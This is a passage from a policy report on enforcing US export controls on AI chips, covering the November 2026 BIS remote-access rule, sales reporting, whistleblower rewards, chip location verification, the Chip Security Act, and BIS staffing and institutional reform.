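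Nvidia's compliance chief will report to the board as well as to Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). This is probably the most valuable of the changes, because a compliance officer who answered only to Huang would have been in an awkward position over Megaspeed, given Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's chief executive. On-site checks could also help if customers let Nvidia's staff open the crates, which did not happen at the site in Malaysia.

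The reorganization gives Nvidia more people to look for diversion and makes it harder for executives to ignore what they find. It does less to ensure that the government learns of those findings. The November 17 announcement says that the outside experts will support the board committee but does not mention reports to BIS. Huang told senators that no company can stop smuggling alone and promised that Nvidia is "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government, but Nvidia would decide what to share.

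Huang's public statements are a reason not to depend on such a promise. He once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted this with the Justice Department's cases, including $510 million worth of diverted servers, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). By December Huang accepted that smuggling was happening, but said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

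Even if Huang accurately described what Nvidia believed, his statement may be little evidence of where the chips went. He also told senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports. Federal investigators had first asked Nvidia for records related to Megaspeed two years earlier.

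## Whether new reporting duties and legal powers would close the gaps

A company that sold AI servers to a data center in Johor in October 2026 generally did not have to find out who would rent them. BIS had held since 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as a "path of least resistance" around the limits on physical shipments.

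In November 2026 BIS partly changed its position. Other proposals would give it more information, better-informed witnesses or larger fines. Some depend much more than others on sellers and data centers telling the truth.

### The November 2026 rule

The first part of the rule requires a license for chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case. The agency exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use.

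"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. If Chinese customers rented all 100 servers in the Johor example, the data center would just exceed the threshold. BIS adds together data centers that are networked to work as one. But a Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies might stay below the threshold at all of them.

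A data center can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips. If it later takes on enough Chinese customers, its owner or operator has to apply for a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The second part of the rule requires a license for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the agency gave no country-by-country evidence. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports on the sales. The exemption covers only this part of the rule, so an American cloud company in Johor still has to consider who its Chinese customers are.

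Southeast Asia will bear much of the cost. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts think closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Malaysian government has nonetheless told data centers to comply with the US rules. BIS gave foreign governments a reason to help by saying it would consider import restrictions, tighter licensing and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

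BIS may have to defend the rule in court. BIS regulates the chips rather than their rental, so its legal position is strong when it tells an exporter not to ship to a particular data center, but less certain when a data center that already owns its chips signs a new customer. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, supports the bill, but its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

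### Dependence on company reports

For data centers, the rule makes BIS more dependent on what companies tell it. BIS requires exporters, foundries and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. But the exporter can learn who rents the servers only by asking the data center, and the data center may know only what its customer wrote on a form. BIS can now punish a false answer, but it still has no routine access to the account records and usage logs that would reveal one.

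The US government's main leverage is over the supply of new chips. A data center operator must replace its hardware every few years to stay in business, so the threat of future restrictions should matter to established companies, but it will not matter to a company that intends to buy once and disappear.

The license requirement for the five countries does more to reduce BIS's dependence on sellers. Exporters must now describe the buyer before they ship, when BIS can still compare the description with its own records, ask for a site visit or refuse. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, and it would presumably have repeated that claim on a license application. But BIS could at least have asked why one company needed so many servers.

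The exemption for American buyers could be a weak point. Many of the largest buyers in the region are American cloud companies, which have too much to lose to smuggle chips, but the defendants in recent smuggling cases include the owners of small companies in California, Texas and Florida. Unless BIS screens exempt buyers carefully, a smuggler who owns an American company could set up a Malaysian subsidiary and buy servers for it without a license, and the exporter would report what looked like a sale to an American company.

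A third part of the rule tightens the presumption that foundries and packagers must make about advanced chips. BIS removed some of the ways to overcome it when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country where such chips require a license. A foundry therefore has less room to accept what a front company like Sophgo says about its own design. There are few enough advanced foundries that BIS can check how they apply the presumption.

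### Whether BIS can process the paperwork

At the 2025 average of 62 days per application, a data center that already serves Chinese companies would have to apply by December 17, 2026 to get an answer before the February deadline. Its application would probably take longer, because officials have to work out who owns the data center and its customers.

If the rule brings in 1,000 applications a year and each takes ten times as much work as an ordinary one, the added work would equal that of 10,000 ordinary applications. That is about a quarter of the number exporters filed in 2023, when BIS had more licensing staff. If Kessler continues to review nearly every license himself, even a larger staff would not remove the delay.

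The reports on exempt American buyers are less of a burden on BIS, because it does not have to decide anything when it receives one. A report that nobody reads will not stop a shipment, but it can still be useful, because an investigator can search it years later and a false statement to BIS is itself a violation.

### Reporting every large sale

Grunewald and Fist propose extending reporting to all large transactions. Anyone who starts a transaction that moves more than 100 controlled items to a foreign location or owner would notify BIS within a month on a standard form, and BIS would keep the notifications in a database. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could introduce this requirement under its existing powers and without a larger budget, and that large sellers could automate the reports from records they already keep.

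This would extend the trail in the Johor example beyond Malaysian customs. The distributor would have to report its delivery to the data center, and the data center would have to report any later sale. A smuggler would either not report the illegal sale to Shenzhen or name a false buyer. But BIS would know which company last reported having the servers and could ask it to produce them.

The threshold of 100 items is too high. The control category that Grunewald and Fist use covers computers as well as assemblies, so a server might count as one item. If it does, the sale of exactly 100 servers in Johor would not qualify, although it involves 800 chips and perhaps $28 million, and neither would Lui's alleged order for 27 servers. BIS could close most of this gap by counting chips rather than servers and by adding up each seller's transactions over a year.

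BIS could also require buyers to confirm their purchases. A distributor that falsely reported a sale to a hospital would then need the hospital to lie too, or would have to invent a hospital. Tax authorities compare sellers' and buyers' invoices for the same reason.

The number of notifications should be manageable. Suppose half of the seven million recent-generation chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 went abroad in batches of 200 eight-chip servers, and each batch changed hands three times. That would have produced about 6,600 reports over the whole period, far fewer than the license applications BIS receives in a year. A lower threshold would multiply the number of reports several times, but software could match most of them.

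BIS has not adopted the proposal. The reporting condition in the November rule is similar but covers only exempt sales in five countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill mainly about location verification, would go further. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill would not require the department to keep this record.

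### Rewards for insiders

Employees often know about violations that their company would never report. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to pay employees who report them between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for tips about securities fraud. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. On the same terms, someone who had reported Applied Materials could have received between $25 million and $76 million.

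Rewards for reporting are well suited to catching chip smugglers because large schemes need many participants. If 20 people know about a scheme and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. That is well above the 23 percent at which smuggling stops being worthwhile for someone who makes a 60 percent profit. The real figure would be lower because people in the same scheme influence one another, but a small change in each person's willingness to report can still greatly change the smuggler's risk.

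The bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would pay whistleblowers from a fund financed by penalties. Grunewald and Fist want the program open to foreigners, since most violations probably take place abroad and the SEC's whistleblower program has received tips from at least 130 countries. They also suggest limiting rewards to violations worth at least $1 million, so that BIS is not overwhelmed by trivial complaints.

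A whistleblower reward that depends on the penalty would still be worth little when the violator is a shell company that will never pay the penalty. A warehouse worker in Johor would have more reason to call BIS if seized chips counted toward the reward. A reward of 10 to 30 percent of the $50 million seizure in Operation Gatekeeper would have paid an informant $5 million to $15 million. BIS agents also have a backlog of leads already, and Grunewald and Fist warn that slow responses have weakened other whistleblower programs.

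Private lawsuits would partly make up for the shortage of agents. Grunewald and Fist want a provision for export controls like the one in the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The Justice Department may take over the case, and if it declines, the person can continue alone. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* notes that such suits made up about 70 percent of cases under the act in fiscal 2022 and brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered.

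Private lawyers would find export cases harder than billing fraud cases. Whether an item needed a license can depend on an engineering judgment by BIS, and some of the evidence may be secret. Companies could also face suits over honest mistakes about rules that their compliance staff struggle to interpret. Congress could limit that risk by allowing private suits only over knowing violations.

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three export control bills that negotiators put in the December 2026 defense bill, and the Senate whistleblower bill is not among them. If the whistleblower bill became law, it would also give company managers a stronger reason to disclose a violation themselves, because any employee who knew about it might report it first.

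### Larger fines

Congressman Self's pending bill for fourfold fines would add no reporting duties, but it would give BIS no new information. It would matter only when investigators find a violation and the violator can pay.

For a smuggler with a 60 percent profit, a fourfold fine would lower the break-even chance of detection from 23 percent to 13 percent. Larger fines could therefore deter some smugglers with US assets if the share of chips caught is near the top of the estimated 4 to 20 percent range, but would do little if it is near the bottom.

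Higher maximum penalties might do more to encourage self-disclosure. For a company in Bosch's position, a fourfold maximum would raise the cost of being caught from $156 million to about $299 million. If BIS still charged $36 million after a confession, staying silent would seem cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below 12 percent, compared with 23 percent now. But if BIS also doubled the discounted penalty, the company's choice would hardly change, because the ratio between the two penalties would stay about the same.

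The companion bill, which would give the government ten years to bring a case, addresses a real problem. Applied Materials and Bosch both settled more than five years after their first violations. Companies negotiating a settlement often agree to suspend the five-year limit, but a smuggler who expects to be charged has no reason to.

### Locating a chip by its response time

All these measures depend on a person reporting something or an investigator finding it, whereas location verification would use the chip itself. In the version that Grunewald and Fist favor, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

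No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes *T* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *vT*/2.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150 kilometers, because a smuggler might use a radio or satellite link for part of the route.

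For example, a server in Singapore might test a chip that is supposedly in Johor, just across the strait. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000.

| Measured delay | Maximum distance by fiber | Maximum distance at light speed | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | The chip is not in China |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | The chip is not in Shenzhen, but could be in Sanya with an unusually direct link |
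| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Nothing useful |

Any reply within 13 milliseconds rules out both cities. The network delay between Johor and Singapore is usually only a few milliseconds, so the chip has several milliseconds left to compute its signature.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. Leaving a computer in Johor to forward the test to Shenzhen would not help, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light. To pass the test, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server, which should be difficult if the chip's designer has protected the key well.

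A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be congested or the chip may be under repair. Testing is also harder near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from it, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to show that the chip is outside China, which leaves almost no time for the chip to compute.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification mandatory. The bill that members of both parties introduced in May 2025 set a six-month deadline for the first requirements. The March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. It also gives the department a year to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The department would then assess stronger mechanisms and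 could require them within another two years. Since the assessment may take two years, chips exported before late 2030 might not need the stronger mechanisms.

Under the bill, the mechanism could be a facility inspection or a company's attestation instead of response-time testing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department's choice will largely determine how effective the law is. An attestation would still rely on the company's own reporting, and the replica servers in the Super Micro case show how a determined smuggler can prepare for a scheduled inspection. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice for this reason, but the bill calls them only "periodic".

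In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of the same requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not put this in writing or confirm it. Foster's account is plausible, though, because measuring network delays and signing messages are both old techniques.

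On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Negotiators released the defense bill on December 8 with the Chip Security Act in it. The House Rules Committee was to consider the text the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish technology news site Techkoll. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. They were not yet law on December 9, and the deadlines in the final text may differ from those in the March version.

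### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can estimate where its chips are. Data center operators install this monitoring service, called Fleet Intelligence, on their servers, and it also reports on the chips' condition and use. Nvidia first offered it to customers as an option, then decided to require foreign cloud companies to use it.

The main advantage of Fleet Intelligence is that Nvidia can extend it to its customers without waiting for Congress or a new generation of chips. It could also show when thousands of chips that should be reporting have stopped, provided Nvidia keeps a list of what it sold and to whom.

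The software's weaknesses come from who controls it. An operator that has sent its servers to China can leave the software off or blame a technical problem, and a reseller that never runs the servers has no running machines to install it on. Nvidia receives the results and decides what to pass on to BIS, unless a law or license condition requires more. Nvidia also has a stake in the results, because it could lose a large customer and be fined if they show that the customer has lost its chips. The Chip Security Act's reporting rule would remove most of Nvidia's discretion over what to report.

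### Objections to location verification

Security experts worry about any feature that lets an outsider communicate with a chip, because an attacker who found a flaw in the feature might be able to disrupt a data center or steal information. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number does not need to accept commands or reveal what it is computing, and outside experts could inspect the code. A remote "kill switch" would be far more dangerous, but location verification doesn't require one.

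The privacy objection is weaker. A delay of three milliseconds reveals only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometers, which the exporter should already know. In Grunewald and Fist's design, the owner starts the test and the chip's designer gets no other data. Fleet Intelligence collects more, so customers have better reason to ask who can see its reports.

Foreign buyers might still not trust American assurances. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, while American lawmakers were calling for chips that could be tracked. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could decide that Chinese chips are safer. For now, the slower speed and short supply of Chinese chips limit that risk, and BIS could offer faster licenses to customers who accept testing. The risk will grow if Chinese chips improve.

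Tampering is the hardest problem. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, install older firmware or block the location test. Each results in a missing report rather than a false location, and honest owners' chips will sometimes fail to report too. Suppose a million covered chips are abroad in 125,000 servers, and 0.5 percent of the servers fail each monthly test for innocent reasons. That would produce 7,500 false alarms a year, about five times the number of end-use checks BIS completes annually.

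BIS would have to let companies look into most failures first, so it would again rely partly on what they say. But failures at a smuggler's data center would be clustered, unlike ordinary faults. If 90 of the 100 servers in Johor stopped responding in the same week, an inspector would know where to go. Some legitimate owners, such as governments with secret work, will keep their chips offline permanently. Inspectors would have to visit those owners unannounced instead.

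Verification would also miss chips that are already in China. A firmware update can add the feature to existing chips, but smugglers will not install it, and a law that applies to new exports does not cover earlier ones.

### How much each measure depends on the seller

The measures below start with those that depend least on the seller's honesty. They exclude larger fines, which provide no information and work only when another source reveals a violation.

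| Measure | Whose honesty it depends on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Response-time tests | The chip's designer, who must protect the keys and pass on failures | An option under the Chip Security Act, which awaits final votes |
| Whistleblower rewards and private suits | One insider | Proposed |
| Notification of sales | Every owner up to the one who diverts the chips | Proposed; partly in force for exempt sales in five countries |
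| Licenses for the five countries | The exporter and buyer, though BIS can check before shipment | In force |
| Fleet Intelligence | The data center's operator, and Nvidia | Nvidia is extending it to foreign cloud companies |
| Limits on renting to Chinese companies | The data center and its customers | In force |

Most of the measures already in force rank near the bottom, but one of them could make the top-ranked one available sooner. Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS could require foreign owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips are not in China. Once Nvidia and its competitors supply the firmware, BIS could attach this condition to the licenses that most exporters now need for Malaysia and Singapore.

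## Whether outside experts or a new institution would do better

Before BIS could attach such a condition to a license, it would need a security engineer to judge whether a chip's firmware really proves where the chip is, and BIS struggles to hire and keep engineers. Some reformers would therefore start by making it easier for BIS to bring in specialists. Others would give BIS a new analysis unit, tie the bureau more closely to other agencies, or merge it into a larger one.

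### The missing skills

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security* argues that writing controls on AI chips takes deep knowledge of the semiconductor supply chain, while enforcing them takes knowledge of China's economy and of how smugglers work. Few people have both kinds of knowledge. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that BIS had not prioritized hiring people with "linguistic, technical, or geopolitical expertise", according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*.

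Chip engineers can decide whether a product needs a license and judge whether a designer's description of a chip is believable. Such a judgment might have exposed Sophgo before TSMC made its dies. Data scientists can match companies across registries that spell their names differently. One person told CSIS that enforcement staff could learn to use a new AI system in hours, but CSIS concluded that BIS would still need specialists to get the full benefit.

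Researchers who read Chinese can use sources that American exporters never see, such as the military contracts that the Georgetown researchers studied. Finance specialists can ask where a buyer's money comes from. Megaspeed had no revenue when Nvidia reviewed it, yet it bought roughly $2 billion of processors, so someone else must have been paying for them or lending it the money.

Software can now do part of this work. Sara Meyers, a former Commerce Department official, argues in the Roosevelt Institute's *Staff Up Quickly and Competently* that agencies rebuilding their staff should use AI for routine document review, data reconciliation and first-pass analysis wherever that is safe. BIS may therefore need fewer people to translate Chinese company filings than it would have a few years ago, though it still needs people who know which filings to distrust.

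### Why specialists are hard to hire

Borman, the former licensing official, said that BIS has trouble hiring and keeping employees partly because they can earn more in industry. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that he recruited people by appealing to the bureau's mission and promising "a lot more responsibility a lot sooner". Some of the senior engineers and EAR experts who had joined on those terms left in 2025.

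Meyers puts base salaries for mid-level and senior federal professionals in expensive cities at $120,000 to $191,000. An experienced engineer at a large chip designer can earn much more, especially with stock included. Hiring is also slow. For most federal jobs, an agency must advertise the position, rate the applicants and follow rules on whom it can choose. The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, and a good engineer may have accepted another offer by then.

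### What the CHIPS office did

The Commerce Department has built a team of chip specialists quickly before. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave it $50 billion for American chipmaking and research, which it managed through two new offices at its standards agency, NIST. Michael Schmidt ran the larger office, which handed out the manufacturing subsidies, and was its first employee. He told the interview newsletter Statecraft that he began in September 2022 with "no people, no processes, no strategy".

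A year later the two offices had hired 149 people, against a goal of 135, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024). By mid-January 2024 they had 187 people, 139 of them in the subsidy office. Meyers, that office's founding chief of staff, says it took an average of 67 days to bring someone on.

The office's leaders came from government, finance and the chip industry. ThePrint listed a chief economist who had worked for the chipmakers Qualcomm and SK Hynix, a chief risk officer who had done the same job at the bank State Street, and a former Goldman Sachs banker. The chief strategy officer came from the White House science office. Meyers says the private-sector people the office needed rarely applied on their own, so its staff sought them out through personal contacts.

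The office had three advantages that BIS lacks. It could spend $780 million on administration, more than three times BIS's entire budget for 2026. NIST assigned four personnel specialists to work only on CHIPS hiring. The office could also avoid most of the usual hiring rules, and under one special authority the department could pay up to 25 experts as much as the vice president's salary, now $284,600.

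Pay was probably not the main attraction for most recruits, since so few could get the special rates. NIST's *Portfolio Manager*, an advertisement for people with strong connections in the chip industry, offered $169,279 to $197,200, only slightly above the normal federal range. Meyers says the office persuaded early- and mid-career professionals by telling them they could make a difference in a short time and then go back to industry.

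At the same pace, BIS would need about two and a half years to fill the 370 enforcement positions it has requested for 2027. Most of those are for criminal investigators, who also need months of training, so it would probably take longer.

The office also hired without an adequate plan. Raimondo had first spoken of a team of about 50, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration picks CHIPS team to handle $52.7 billion in semiconductor funding*. By January 2024 the two offices expected to need 284 people. The inspector general found that they had never assessed which skills they lacked or what would happen if jobs stayed vacant, and officials replied that they had been in too much of a hurry to do so.

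In early March 2025, 60 of the subsidy office's 140 employees left within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Twenty had accepted an offer to resign. Meyers says the administration fired 40, and that it could do so easily because people hired outside the normal system are on probation for two years. Days later, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk ally leading CHIPS Act office purge* reported that only 14 percent of the original staff remained. An engineer considering a similar job at BIS might reasonably wonder whether the job would survive the next change of leadership.

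### Hiring, borrowing and buying expertise

The BIS STRENGTH Act would give BIS some of the same hiring powers. It would let the bureau employ up to 25 technical experts from outside the civil service, including semiconductor engineers, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 7003* (2026), puts the cost at $45 million through 2031, or about $390,000 per expert per year. That is less than the roughly $485,000 for each new agent or support specialist in the bureau's 2027 budget request. If all 25 were engineers, BIS's technical staff would grow by three quarters from its 2025 level of 33.

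The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, and a senator introduced a companion in August, according to AIP's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026). CBO assumed BIS would begin recruiting in fiscal 2026, but Congress had not passed the bill by the end of that year.

The bill's sponsor, Jefferson Shreve, also offered a version as an amendment to a larger bill in June. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), experts could serve for five years, with a possible sixth. Their basic pay could not exceed the top rate for senior federal specialists, so it would be lower than the best pay at the CHIPS office. BIS would have to tell Congress each year which skills it lacked, how it had tried to find them within the civil service, and what the outside experts had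 achieved.

That annual report would be useful because BIS seems unlikely to publish one otherwise. The Commerce Department agreed in June 2025 that BIS needed a long-term workforce plan, but in December it told GAO it did not intend to respond further to any of GAO's four recommendations.

BIS could use engineers on five-year terms for problems such as designing location tests, but it needs permanent engineers to determine whether a machine requires a license, because they may have to testify years later. Applied Materials settled three and a half years after its first known subpoena, and a criminal trial can take place later still. If the engineer who made the determination had left, prosecutors would have to call back a witness who might by then work for a chip company.

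BIS could also borrow people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and some other organizations lend staff to federal agencies. A professor who studies Chinese industry could spend two years at BIS without giving up a permanent post. The Defense Production Act provides for a reserve of industry executives the government can call on in a defense emergency. The CHIPS office used neither, though it did have a few people on loan from elsewhere in the government. Meyers thinks both options deserve more attention.

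Buying analysis makes the most sense for skills that BIS needs only occasionally. The bureau has no reason to maintain a laboratory for taking chips apart if it needs a few dozen chips examined a year. But someone at BIS still has to judge whether companies flagged by purchased software are really suspicious.

Nonprofit research centers that work mainly for the government are a middle option. They can pay more than the civil service, and they do not sell chips. *Blueprint for Action* (2021), by the federal AI commission NSCAI, recommended that Commerce find centers with expertise in the technologies it was considering controlling and ask Congress for money to expand their work on export controls.

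Another pending bill would create committees of outside experts to review controls on technologies ranging from chips to robotics. Representative Michael McCaul introduced the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) in the House in April, and senators followed in June. According to ExecutiveGov, members would sign non-disclosure agreements, and new members would replace them every three years. Such committees could help BIS write clearer rules, for example by explaining what engineers mean by "computer". They are poorly suited to investigations because their members may work for the companies under suspicion.

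### Experts who come from industry and go back

When the CHIPS office hired bankers, senators complained in a letter that the new hires might favor "previous — or potentially future — employers, clients, or colleagues" (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). Favoritism toward future employers is harder to prevent, because officials can sell their shares in an old employer but can't be made to give up hope of a new job. The CHIPS office recruited people partly by pointing to the prospect of returning to industry, and Borman told BIS recruits that they would get to meet industry leaders.

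The risk may be greater at BIS. A subsidy officer who favors a company has to approve a grant that other applicants and Congress can see. A BIS engineer could help a company by concluding that its chip falls just under a control threshold, or by advising an agent that a lead is not worth pursuing, and outsiders might never learn of either decision. An expert might also be too hard on a former employer's competitor.

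To guard against conflicts of interest, the CHIPS office examined candidates' financial interests before making an offer, required them to sell broad categories of stock, and trained new hires in ethics rules from their first day. It also borrowed procedures from the review of research grants, in which reviewers step aside when they have a connection to an applicant.

Recusing engineers from cases involving their former employers works less well in an industry with so few companies. If BIS hired eight AI chip engineers and five had worked for Nvidia, only three could work on cases involving the company whose chips smugglers want most. BIS could reduce the problem by recruiting some engineers from universities, national laboratories and companies that do not sell AI chips. It could also let a former Nvidia engineer explain how the company's records work while somebody else decides what they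 prove.

Shreve's amendment contains no conflict-of-interest rules, though general federal ethics law would still apply. Its annual report would cover the experts' qualifications and duties, but not their later jobs. Requiring BIS to report where each expert worked before and after serving would cost almost nothing. It would alert Congress to a problem if, for example, half of those who decided which chips needed licenses joined chip companies within a year.

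Refusing to hire from industry would also have a drawback, because BIS already relies on companies to explain their products, and an official who has never designed a chip is poorly placed to dispute those explanations.

### An analysis unit inside BIS

Even good specialists can accomplish little if nobody shares data with them or acts on their findings. The most modest institutional proposal is CSIS's 2022 plan to strengthen analysis within BIS. Its technology budget would also pay for data scientists and training. Including extra enforcement staff and secure offices, the plan would cost $44.6 million a year.

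That estimate is now somewhat low. CSIS allowed about $383,000 for each of 48 enforcement positions. At the average cost in the 2027 budget request, those positions would cost $23 million instead of $18 million. The total would then be about $50 million, or 11 percent of the request. Data and software prices may have changed too.

BIS would not need a new law for this, because its Office of Enforcement Analysis already does such work on a smaller scale. But the plan would be better at exposing front companies than at finding servers that have disappeared, for the reasons given in the Johor example.

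### Intelligence agencies and prosecutors

Intelligence agencies could supply some of the information that commercial data lacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new effort, led by the Commerce Department, to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls. It suggested using the results to decide where to increase inspections, but set no budget or deadline for the effort.

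BIS can use intelligence that is too secret for a trial to refuse a license, put a company on the Entity List or send an officer to a warehouse. These actions are more likely than a trial to stop a shipment in time. A few analysts with high-level clearances, working alongside their intelligence counterparts, might therefore be more useful than one would expect from so small a group.

Cooperation would also require BIS to share more of its information, and its record on this is poor. Other departments have difficulty seeing its files, and officials told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions without consulting the departments that had agreed on them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

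The Disruptive Technology Strike Force lets prosecutors join a case early and tell agents what evidence a court will require, before a witness leaves the country or a company deletes its emails. But joint teams do not settle which department is in charge when the departments' interests differ. The strike force had existed for two and a half years when the Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to pause its work on Megaspeed.

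Task forces are also easy to abolish, because department heads can create and end them without Congress's approval. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, which had pursued violations of the sanctions and export controls on Russia.

### A single agency

The most ambitious proposal would combine export controls and sanctions in one agency. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended this in its 2025 annual report. The new agency, which Congress has not created, would include BIS and the Treasury office that administers sanctions, among others.

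The commission had earlier suggested a less drastic change, a group chaired by the secretary of defense with members from Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the White House science office. According to Cotoia, the group would identify new technologies and direct BIS "to implement export controls" on them. This would move important decisions out of Commerce without moving the staff, but it would do little to improve enforcement once a rule was in place.

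The best argument for a merger is that the agencies sometimes work against each other. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee suspected that BIS was sending companies letters requiring licenses for particular exports in order to stop other agencies from "taking more consequential actions". A single head could settle such disputes. A merged agency could also choose more freely between tools. A distributor in Johor with no American assets can ignore a BIS fine, but its bank will probably comply with a Treasury sanction that threatens the bank's access to dollars.

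However, Treasury can already impose such a sanction if it has the legal grounds, so a single agency might act faster but would gain no new power. Merging the agencies would also remove some useful disagreement. Defense, Energy and State can now object to a license that Commerce wants to grant, but in a single agency, a director who wanted to approve the license could overrule the objections.

A merger would also interrupt enforcement. Suppose 450 BIS employees spent a fifth of their time for 18 months moving files, changing systems and adjusting to new managers. That would take 135 person-years, slightly more than the 125 that the 25 outside experts would provide in five years. Congress also tends to move duties without the staff and money to carry them out. When Commerce took over licensing firearms exports from State, it received none of the staff or money State had used for the job, according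 to CSIS.

Finally, a new agency would inherit the old agencies' data. Officials who knew about payments would work more closely with those who knew about shipments, which might expose some front companies. But the agency would still not have the delivery notes that the Johor distributor keeps in its own office. Of the designs below, only the first two would bring in much information that the government's enforcers do not already have.

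| Design | Status in early December 2026 | New information for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger analysis unit inside BIS | Proposed | Commercial records |
| Joint effort with intelligence agencies | Called for in the July 2025 AI Action Plan | Intelligence, much of it secret |
| Disruptive Technology Strike Force | Created in February 2023 | Little beyond what members share |
| Task Force KleptoCapture | Disbanded in February 2025 | None now |
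| Defense-chaired group directing BIS | Proposed | Little |
| Single agency for export controls and sanctions | Proposed | Little beyond what its parts already hold |

### What partner governments can enforce

None of these bodies would have police powers in Malaysia, Taiwan or Germany. American officials depend on partner governments to search a warehouse or question a company director, and those governments enforce their own laws. Extradition treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries.

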